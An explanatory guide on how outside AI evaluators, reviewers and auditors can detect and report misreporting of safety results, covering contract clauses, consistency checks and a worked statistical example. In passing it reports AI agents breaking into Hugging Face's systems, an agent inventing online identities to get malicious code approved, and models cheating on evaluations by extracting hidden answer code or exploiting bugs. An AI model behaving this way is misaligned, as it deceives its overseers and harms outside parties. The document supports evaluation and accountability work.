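# How outside evaluators, reviewers and auditors can report suspected misreporting of AI safety results

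## Who checks AI developers' safety claims, and what counts as misreporting

AI developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and behaviour and publish the results themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all do this. Most readers have to take the results on trust, because the tests run on the developer's own systems and sometimes on models that nobody outside can use. A growing number of third parties, the outside people and organisations that test, review or audit a developer's work, now see part of the information behind the published results. One of them may suspect misreporting, which means stating, omitting or describing safety results in a way that misleads readers, whether deliberately or recklessly.

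### What developers publish

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, content the model should refuse to produce, mental-health conversations with simulated users, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). Names vary between companies. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes that Google mostly publishes "model cards", and that Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose for its Copilot products.

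A system card is based on the developer's safety framework, a standing policy that sets out which dangers the developer will test for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a typical procedure in two stages. Staff first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A score in a system card can therefore affect what the company does, because the second stage never starts if the score is just under the threshold.

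Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues for a conclusion about the overall danger its models pose. Under the current version of its framework, it publishes these every three to six months, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and the company has said it will work towards having outsiders review them publicly.

Users, investors, insurers and policymakers rely on these documents, and few of them could repeat the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares a system card to a company's financial statements, and the developer's safeguards to the internal controls that an accountant would examine. The comparison is useful for thinking about misreporting because accounting has long separated a company's statements from an outsider's check of them, whereas AI developers mostly publish their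 statements without such a check.

### Who checks, and how much they can see

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, reserve "third party" for researchers who have no contract with the developer and call contracted testers "second party", while Brundage and colleagues use "third party" for both. An evaluator's ability to spot a false account depends less on the contract than on the access that comes with it, and that access varies widely.

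Evaluators with model access run their own tests. They usually send prompts through an API (an interface that lets one program query another) to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access and report that most evaluators get nothing deeper. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, got more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

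Even that kind of access may not reveal misreporting. The Frontier Model Forum separates assessments that examine the developer's own tests from assessments in which outsiders apply their own methods. An evaluator that uses its own methods and gets a worse result than the developer has learned something about the model, but possibly nothing about the developer's honesty, because the two tests were different. The evaluator does know better than any reader what it tested, for how long, and what it told the company afterwards.

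Embedded evaluators see far more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. It dates the first to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October 2026, six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and roughly the same tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or most details of model architecture.

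Calling evaluators "embedded" guarantees little by itself. OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and talks with researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs". MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that this looked much more restrictive than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

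Reviewers of risk reports read the developer's argument, ask for the evidence behind it and judge whether the evidence supports the argument, usually without rerunning any tests. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. Anthropic supplied an unredacted version, and METR reviewed the text of 11 February and then a revised text of 3 March. A reviewer who sees the unredacted report can notice if the public version leaves out something important, but cannot easily tell if a figure was already wrong when the developer put it in the report. Outside review is also not automatic. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, had the authority to ask for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but did not use it.

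Auditors required by law are the newest kind of outside checker. Under Illinois' SB 315, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the act. These auditors are unlikely to catch every false statement. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that the rigorous auditing they recommend for frontier developers did not yet exist. They propose four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. Financial auditors still have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud after more than a century of practice.

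Academics, independent researchers, and the peer reviewers who judge a developer's paper for a journal or conference have no contract with the developer. They see what the public sees, plus any data or code the authors submit. For some claims this is enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with scores from its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that most matched closely. This is mildly reassuring, but GPQA measures scientific knowledge, and outsiders can rerun it, so a developer that inflated its score would risk being caught quickly. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in the card, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks. The Epoch comparison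 is little evidence of whether developers report results like these accurately.

### The forms misreporting takes

The clearest form of misreporting is an invented result. For example, a developer might write in a system card that biologists spent two weeks trying to extract dangerous instructions from a model and failed, when no such trial took place. Someone embedded in the company might look for the trial's records and find none, but an outside reader would have no evidence that the result was invented.

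An altered result comes from a test that did take place, but someone changed the figures before publication. For example, testers might get past the safeguards in 30 of 200 attempts and the developer might report 3, or a manager might reclassify most of the successful attempts as invalid after seeing the total. Medical researchers call inventing results fabrication and altering them falsification, and treat both as misconduct.

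Selective omission is harder to classify as misreporting, because every safety document leaves things out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines which details of chemical and biological tests developers included and omitted in three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An omission may be innocent, since some details would help an attacker and others are trade secrets. It becomes misreporting when the missing information would have changed the reader's conclusion and the developer hides the omission. If a company runs four tests of whether a model helps with bioweapons, finds one result above its threshold, and publishes the other three as its full assessment, it has misled its readers even though the published results are accurate.

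An openly declared redaction is different because readers know that something was removed, even if they think the cuts went too far. When METR published its analysis of the pace of AI development at Anthropic in November 2026, the company had removed a good deal of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "this makes it harder for others to check METR's work".

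Critics call it safetywashing when a company publishes many metrics that have little to do with actual safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses it alongside selective disclosure, and the two overlap. But each published number may be accurate and complete, so a complaint of misreporting based on safetywashing alone would probably fail.

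Outdated data misleads when the developer omits the date or the model version. For example, a developer might test a checkpoint in March, keep training the model until May, and release it in June with the March figures presented as results for the released model. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing both the model and the software around it. Using old data is not misreporting in itself. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July, which Mowshowitz thought a long delay at the current pace of development, but readers who know the cut-off date can allow for it.

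Finally, a developer can misdescribe what an outside evaluator found. For example, an evaluator might spend five days with a model, find no way past its safeguards, and tell the company that five days were too few to conclude anything. The developer might then write in the system card that independent experts confirmed the safeguards. The evaluator may be the only outsider able to see the mismatch, and current practices make this worse because readers cannot question an evaluator they cannot identify. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards frequently mention outside testers only in general terms, with little about their methods, and that Google DeepMind often refers to third-party assessment without identifying who did it.

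### Errors, weak tests and disagreements

Much of what is wrong in safety documents is honest error, not misreporting. The Frontier Model Forum says outsiders who repeat a developer's test tend to find bugs in the original code, scoring methods with an unnoticed bias, and models that respond very differently to a slightly reworded prompt. Models also give varying answers to identical questions, so two careful teams can report different figures. When a developer makes such a mistake in good faith, the remedy is to correct the published result.

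Weak methods are a separate complaint from misreporting. A test meant to measure whether a model could help to build a biological weapon may instead measure general knowledge of microbiology. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, criticises developers for not explaining how they get from their test results to their conclusions. If that criticism is right, readers should trust the conclusions less. But if a developer describes a poor test accurately, readers have the information they need to see that it is poor.

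Open disagreement about a safety claim, even when sharp, is not in itself misreporting. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rejected the argument: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR reached that view after seeing non-public material. It did not accuse Anthropic of presenting false data, and both positions are public, so readers can compare them. If Anthropic had then cited the review as an endorsement, it would have misreported METR's conclusion.

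### False accounts and flawed models

A report of misreporting concerns what a developer told its readers, while a flaw report concerns what a model does. The two need different handling, and most existing procedures are for flaws. Longpre and Appel propose a standard flaw report form, in which a researcher identifies the system, describes the problem and how to reproduce it, and names the policy that the behaviour violates. They also want developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and a coordination centre to pass each report to every company affected, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. Sensitive flaws would be published only after the companies had had time to fix them.

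That design assumes that the developer wants to know about a flaw so that its engineers can fix the model, which benefits everyone. But someone who alleges that a developer misreported its safety results is accusing the recipient of the report. Although delaying disclosure protects the public when the report describes a dangerous jailbreak, here it may only protect the company from embarrassment.

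One discovery can call for both a flaw report and a misreporting report. A researcher who finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent has found a flaw. If the researcher then learns that the developer's own testers had found the same prompt before release, but the developer stated in the system card that no such prompt had worked, that false statement calls for a second report. Reporting both problems only through a flaw channel would get the prompt blocked but could leave the false statement in the system card.

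A third party with a suspicion of that second sort has four possible recipients:

- the developer, starting with a senior employee responsible for safety and going up, if necessary, to the board or an oversight body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for serious concerns;
- a public authority with powers over the developer or over the kind of statement it made;
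- the journal or conference, if the claim appeared in a paper;
- the public, through the third party's own publication or through the press.

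## Terms to settle before an evaluation begins

A contract signed months earlier often determines whether a third party can report a suspicion to any of these four recipients. Developers usually want a confidentiality agreement, which limits what the third party may disclose, before they share non-public information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large developers, treats such agreements as one of the things an assessor needs before getting privileged access. If an evaluator signs a broad agreement and later reads a false sentence about its own work in a system card, it can complain to the developer, but telling anyone else may breach the contract. Some statutes override these agreements, but relying on one means hiring a lawyer and accepting some uncertainty.

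Evaluators have the most bargaining power before the work starts, when the developer still wants their expertise and perhaps the right to say that outsiders tested the model. Even then, they may not have much. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess, with no uniform rules in place.

### Where the guidance comes from

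Evaluators have written the most specific guidance. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how SecureBio meets AEF-1's main points.

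In September 2026 the heads of several developers promised outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues record that Sam Altman of OpenAI then also committed to employee-like access, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Later that month executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

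These promises are not contracts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed them but warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose five conditions cover independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, retaliation and access.

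The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives evaluators a little leverage. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", so they may need an evaluator as much as the evaluator needs access. The meaning of "independent" is not yet settled. The European Commission's AI Office asked experts about it in its *Call for participants* (2026) for a workshop, and has since published a report on the discussion, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

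The Frontier Model Forum's report is the least useful on contracts. It recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, leaves funding and the sharing of findings as future work, and does not cover editorial control, correction or retaliation.

### Seven clauses

The table below gives a weak and a strong version of each clause. It uses the earlier example, in which an evaluator tested a model for five days with inconclusive results and the system card described those results as confirming the safeguards.

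| Clause | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer decides whether any findings appear. The evaluator cannot tell the public that it reached no conclusion. | The evaluator may publish its own report without approval. Readers can compare the report with the system card. |
| Editorial control | The developer approves the wording. "Too little time to conclude" may become "found no way past the safeguards". | The developer may point out factual errors, and the evaluator decides the wording. Its caveat is on record before any dispute. |
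| Redaction | The developer may remove anything non-public, including the length of the test. | The developer may redact only on listed grounds and by a deadline. The evaluator says whether the cuts affect its conclusions. |
| Payment | Part of the fee is due only if the developer accepts the report. Objecting could cost the evaluator money. | The fee does not depend on the findings, or comes from elsewhere, and the evaluator discloses it. |
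| Correction | The contract has no such clause. The evaluator first sees the sentence when everyone else does. | The evaluator sees passages about its work before release and may correct them publicly afterwards. |
| Reports to authorities | Confidentiality has no exceptions. The evaluator has to rely on whatever protection the law gives. | The evaluator may report to authorities without asking or warning the developer. |
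| Retaliation | The contract has no such clause. The developer can sue or end the evaluator's access. | The developer promises not to sue, or withdraw access or funding, over findings or reports made in good faith. |

### Publication and editorial control

Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that range from complete silence about an assessment to a detailed public report. One compromise is an exit clause, under which the developer can block the findings but must still disclose the purpose and dates of the work. They think this might persuade more developers to take part. In the example, readers could learn that the test lasted only five days, but not what the evaluator thought of the result. The paper itself recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, with a guarantee that the developer cannot block the findings. METR's Frontier Risk Report is a precedent, since METR could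 publish it without approval from the four developers that took part.

SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where it thinks disclosure is appropriate, "to avoid our findings being taken out of context". This deals with much of the problem in the example, because the evaluator's account comes out at about the same time as the system card and readers can see its caveat without the evaluator having to accuse anyone. The report's level of detail also matters. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it.

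Editorial control includes control over how the evaluation is done. SecureBio's version of AEF-1 leaves the choice of methods, the analysis, the interpretation and the write-up to the evaluator. The choice of methods matters because a developer that picks the tests can pick easy ones and then accurately report the evaluator's reassuring results. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants companies to let evaluators say where their conclusions differ from those of the company's own staff. An evaluator with that right can put a disagreement on the record while it is still an ordinary professional one.

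If the developer controls the report's text, any complaint the evaluator makes later may also be weaker. When the evaluator objects to the system card, the developer can quote its own softened wording from a report that carries the evaluator's name.

### Redaction

Some redaction is legitimate, and evaluators want it too. SecureBio, for example, withholds material that could help someone cause biological harm. People disagree about when a developer may redact, and the two best-known lists of acceptable grounds differ.

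The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. Amodei's proposal, as Charnock and colleagues summarise it, would allow them for information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. "Commercially sensitive" is the vaguest term on either list, and it could cover a bad safety result because such a result can drive customers away. Amodei rules out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but a developer will rarely give that as its reason. A careful evaluator would therefore want the contract to define "commercially sensitive" and to say who decides when the two sides disagree about a passage.

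The Forum also wants a time limit on redaction. Without one, a developer can keep a report under review until the model has been on sale for months and few people still care what the system card claimed.

Both SecureBio and Charnock et al. want the evaluator to state whether the redactions affect its conclusions. This helps in a dispute over misreporting because readers can learn that something important is missing without learning what it is. It only works if the developer cannot redact the statement.

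### Payment and other ties

Payment terms can give an evaluator a financial reason to stay silent, even though they rarely forbid it to speak. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on money from the companies whose products they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out any reward that depends on the findings, and any other significant business between the evaluator and the company. SecureBio asks some for-profit companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money for other assessments, and discloses in every public report whether it received funding.

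Disclosing the payment also helps the evaluator if it later accuses the developer of misreporting, because the developer can't discredit the evaluator by revealing a payment that was already disclosed. Few evaluators seem to make this disclosure. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most omitted the evaluators' conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had.

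Even if evaluators are banned from taking payment for good results, they can have many other ties to AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the employment check in AEF-1 misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His example is an imaginary evaluator who receives a lucrative offer from the developer during the evaluation.

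As a partial remedy, Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Bank supervision, nuclear regulation and financial auditing already have such rules. Charnock and colleagues concede that this would make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts. It would address Bak-Coleman's objection about job offers, but it would do nothing about donors or about his complaint that the hope of future access can shape what an evaluator writes now.

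### The developer's description of the findings

Most of the guidance concerns what the evaluator may publish. Much less of it covers the developer's own account of the evaluation, although that is where an evaluator is most likely to see misreporting at first hand. Neither the AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions nor the terms that Charnock and colleagues recommend include a right to check that account before release or correct it afterwards. The right to publish an independent report is only a partial substitute, because many people will read the system card and never look for the report.

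A workable clause would require the developer to send the evaluator, a set number of days before release, every passage that mentions the evaluator's work or relies on it without naming it. If the evaluator objected, the developer would have to change the passage or print the objection next to it. If the developer did neither, the evaluator could publish a correction and quote as much of its confidential findings as the correction required. The clause should also cover later statements, since a developer can describe the work less carefully in a press interview or a submission to a regulator than in a system card.

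Developers would have reason to resist letting evaluators review a system card before release, because system cards often change until the last day and waiting for comments could delay the release. A short review period, limited to the passages about the evaluator's own work, would address most of this concern. If a developer refuses even that, the evaluator could still ask for the right to publish a short statement of the evaluation's scope, dates and overall conclusion. Such a statement would be enough to show that the system card in the five-day example was wrong.

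### Confidentiality, authorities and records

A confidentiality agreement can restrict an evaluator's reports to authorities even if it doesn't mention such reports. If it covers everything the evaluator learned and lists no exceptions, a cautious lawyer will advise against sending anything to a regulator. A clause that requires the evaluator to notify the developer before any disclosure is less severe, but it warns the company that a report is coming. Charnock and colleagues caution that strict notification and review requirements could delay disclosures or discourage evaluators from raising concerns.

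Their paper recommends that agreements preserve whatever legal whistleblowing rights the evaluator has and include confidentiality exceptions that let the evaluator use those rights. It also suggests agreeing beforehand on which government body would receive a serious concern, how serious the concern must be, and what the evaluator would still have to remove from the report. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions are narrower on this point. They would limit confidentiality agreements and give evaluators "prompt and unfiltered communication" with company boards and other oversight bodies, but they do not mention regulators.

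Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an exception allowing evaluators to take their findings to a government may make developers less willing to admit evaluators, and that the parties may struggle to define which events it covers. Naming particular authorities and kinds of concern, such as a suspected false statement in a legally required document, would make the exception easier to accept, but would leave out concerns that nobody foresaw.

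Permission to report is of little use without evidence. Agreements often restrict taking copies off-site and set rules for keeping, reviewing or deleting an evaluator's notes. An evaluator who works only on company equipment could finish an assessment with no record except the published report, and so be unable to show what it told the developer six months earlier. Charnock and colleagues list escrow as one option, in which a neutral party holds the notes. This would preserve them without leaving the developer's secrets on an outsider's laptop. The contract would need to specify who can open the notes, and a developer accused of misreporting should not be able to block access.

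### Protection from retaliation

Researchers without a contract have the least protection. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. For this reason, some researchers have called for a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take action against good-faith work. An evaluator with a contract can have that promise written into it.

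Evaluation agreements can follow a model from cybersecurity. In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised and commit not to sue the researcher. That commitment concerns testing, but an evaluator who suspects misreporting also needs protection for what they say about it. Otherwise, the developer could still sue for defamation or breach of confidence.

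The protection that Charnock and colleagues propose covers testing within the agreed scope and "reporting findings through the agreed process". If that process consists only of a report to the developer's safety team, an evaluator who goes to the board or a regulator has stepped outside it and may lose the protection. It is safer to include every recipient the evaluator might need when the process is first agreed.

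Evaluators also need protection from forms of retaliation other than lawsuits. The AI Evaluator Forum wants funding arrangements that assure evaluators they will still have money after an unflattering report. Charnock and colleagues add that individual evaluators need protection from their own employers, since an evaluation organisation may care more about its relationship with the developer than about one employee's suspicion. Future access is the hardest to protect by contract. A developer can promise not to end an assessment early because of its findings, but it can still decline to arrange another one without giving a reason.

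### Terms METR and Redwood accepted

The first two embedded assessments had both strong and weak terms. Charnock and colleagues describe METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 as a one-off, with only tentative plans for a follow-up. METR shared its findings with the company before publishing them, and its report describes no formal procedure for escalating a concern if Anthropic had declined to act. The results then went into the Frontier Risk Report, which METR was free to publish. That report acknowledges that some supporting context is missing but does not mark each omission, so readers cannot tell exactly where material was cut.

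In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They planned two days on site at OpenAI but spent six, after the company agreed to further visits so that they could settle open questions and address limitations in earlier drafts. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

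OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. Had it used that right in full, the public would have learned little more than that the investigation took place. OpenAI did not do so, and the published report sets out the evidence, the methods, the limits on access and the significance of the redactions. But the evaluators depended on OpenAI's restraint for this, and a company accused of misleading the public would have much less reason to show restraint.

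Charnock and colleagues do not say who paid for either engagement, though their account is otherwise fairly detailed. The omission matters because a reader judging how free METR and Redwood were to criticise their hosts would probably ask about money first.

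## Telling misreporting from error and disagreement

When an evaluator's notes differ from a system card, the explanation is often innocent, such as a difference in test settings. The evaluator should compare the settings one at a time before suggesting to anyone that the developer misled its readers.

### Seven checks, in order

The checks follow the order of a test, from the model tested to the sentence published, because there is no point in arguing about scoring if the two sides tested different models.

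| Check | What a match rules out | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | The developer's figure belongs to an earlier or later version of the model. | The model's exact identifier, the date of each run, and any message about a change of version |
| Same safeguards | One side tested the bare model and the other tested it with filters on. | The developer's written description of the active safeguards, and examples of blocked requests |
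| Same task set | One side used easier tasks. | The task list with its version number, and a note of any broken tasks |
| Same number of attempts | One side gave the model more tries, time or computing power. | Attempts per task, limits on time and text length, and the reasoning setting |
| Same scoring rule | The same answer counted as a success for one side and a failure for the other. | The scoring instructions or code, and the model's raw answers |
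| Same exclusions | One side dropped or reclassified some runs. | A list of every run, with the reason and date for each exclusion |
| Same wording of the conclusion | The figures agree, but the developer's sentence claims more than they support. | The conclusion the evaluator sent to the developer, and a dated copy of the published page |

The two sides can easily end up with different checkpoints. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, quotes a benchmark researcher at Snorkel AI who says that the checkpoint, settings and grading are typically still changing in the last few days. A complaint can also be entirely about a switch of versions. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had raised Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version unavailable to the public. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company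 had "fudged" the results. Those scores measured ability, not safety, but a developer could make the same substitution in a safety test.

Two true statements about a model can seem contradictory when they describe it with different safeguards. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic agent had invented online identities to get malicious code approved. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*, Anthropic replied that the normal safety layers were off during the test, and AISI said that it routinely tests models this way. AISI's result therefore does not contradict a claim by Anthropic about the model with those layers on.

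Task sets may not match even if they use the same questions. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has warned that results can change when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are made open-ended.

The number of attempts allowed can greatly affect a score. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). When Google DeepMind recalculated its score on a test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Developers also misdescribe test limits by accident. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed its description of one test from a limit of one million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) to no limit. Anyone who had rerun the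 test from the first description would have applied a limit that Anthropic had not.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, says that evaluators comparing models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. It says prompts may reasonably differ if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. It also advises evaluators who refine a test during testing to document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. These records can later show when an evaluator adopted a rule.

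Wording can mislead even when every number is right. Three days after Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

### What a reader without notes can check

A reviewer or academic who did not run the test has to rely on the published account, which often omits these details. *Audit Cards* proposes a template for recording them that covers who did the evaluation, what they tested, how they tested it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (how the developer chose and paid them), and any independent review. The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each heading, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35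 for access and resources, which covers whether the safeguards were on and how much time and computing power the evaluators had. Readers of most of these reports could not have completed the second check.

A gap of this kind is a reason to ask a question, but it is poor evidence of misreporting, since omitting such details was normal. Complete documentation does not prove that results are accurate, because a developer could fill in every heading of a template and still enter a false figure. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a newer format, warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation.

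### A hypothetical example: 15 successes in 50 runs

Suppose an evaluator has a model try 50 times to break into a simulated company network, and the model succeeds 15 times, or 30%. The developer then writes in the system card that external testing found a success rate "below 10%".

The evaluator can first ask whether luck explains the gap. If the true rate is 10% and the 50 runs are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 15 or more is the sum of C(50, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ for every k from 15 to 50. This is about 0.00007, or 7 in 100,000, and it would be smaller still for any true rate below 10%. The chance of 8 or more successes is about 12 in 100, so a result of 8 would give the evaluator little reason to complain. If the 50 runs were really ten tasks tried five times each, runs on the same task would tend to succeed or fail together, and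 the chance of 15 or more successes would be higher than the formula gives.

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation doesn't show whether the developer was honest. The evaluator goes through the checks and finds that the checkpoint, safeguards, tasks, attempts and scoring all match, but the exclusions differ. Someone at the developer flagged 11 of the 15 successes as cheating, because the model had found the password in a file that the test's designers had left there by mistake. If the developer counts those 11 runs as failures, the success rate is 4 in 50, or 8%, and "below 10%" is arithmetically correct. If it discards them, the rate is 4 in 39, or 10.3%, and "below 10%" is wrong.

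The question is now whether the developer disclosed the exclusion. One sentence would be enough, saying that the evaluator recorded 15 successes and that the developer reclassified 11 of them, and why. Readers could then judge the decision themselves. Many would agree with it if the test was meant to measure hacking skill, because a real company would not leave the same file exposed. But if the test was meant to show whether the model stays within its instructions, removing the 11 runs hides the most important result.

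Without that sentence, the evaluator has a serious complaint even if the exclusion was sensible. The developer attributed the 8% figure to external testing, but it is the developer's own reading of the data, and the external tester found 30%. The evaluator should then find out whether the developer applied its rule on cheating to its other models, and when it adopted the rule, since a rule written down before the test is easier to defend than one adopted after someone saw the total.

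A weaker complaint, which needs no inside knowledge, is that even the developer's own count does not establish that the true rate is below 10%. ISED recommends that almost all evaluations come with a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The same calculation for 4 successes in 50 gives about 3% to 19%. But a developer that prints "4 of 50" next to the claim has drawn a weak inference without hiding the count behind it.

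### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) faced the same choice about cheating when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

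METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is over twenty times the lowest, although all three use the same answers from the same model.

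The choice also affects comparisons between companies. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A developer that published only one of these numbers, without the rule used to calculate it, could make the model look unremarkable or exceptionally capable, depending on which number it chose.

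METR published all three figures, explained the rule behind each, and said it considered none of them robust measurements. Someone who thinks METR chose the wrong standard method can use those figures to argue against it. This case is therefore not misreporting, even though the scoring choice changed the headline figure far more than the scoring choice in the hypothetical example did.

A rule on cheating matters more for some models than for others. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes tests by the security company Gray Swan in which the rate of cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Excluding cheating runs without disclosing it could change most of the Gemini model's results but would hardly affect GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

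### Critiques of developers' safety reports

Critics of these reports mostly object to the step from the results to the conclusion. For example, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its model o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It concluded that o3 was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but had not reached that point, and it did not explain what result would have changed that conclusion. The inference is weak, but nothing in it suggests that the reported results are false.

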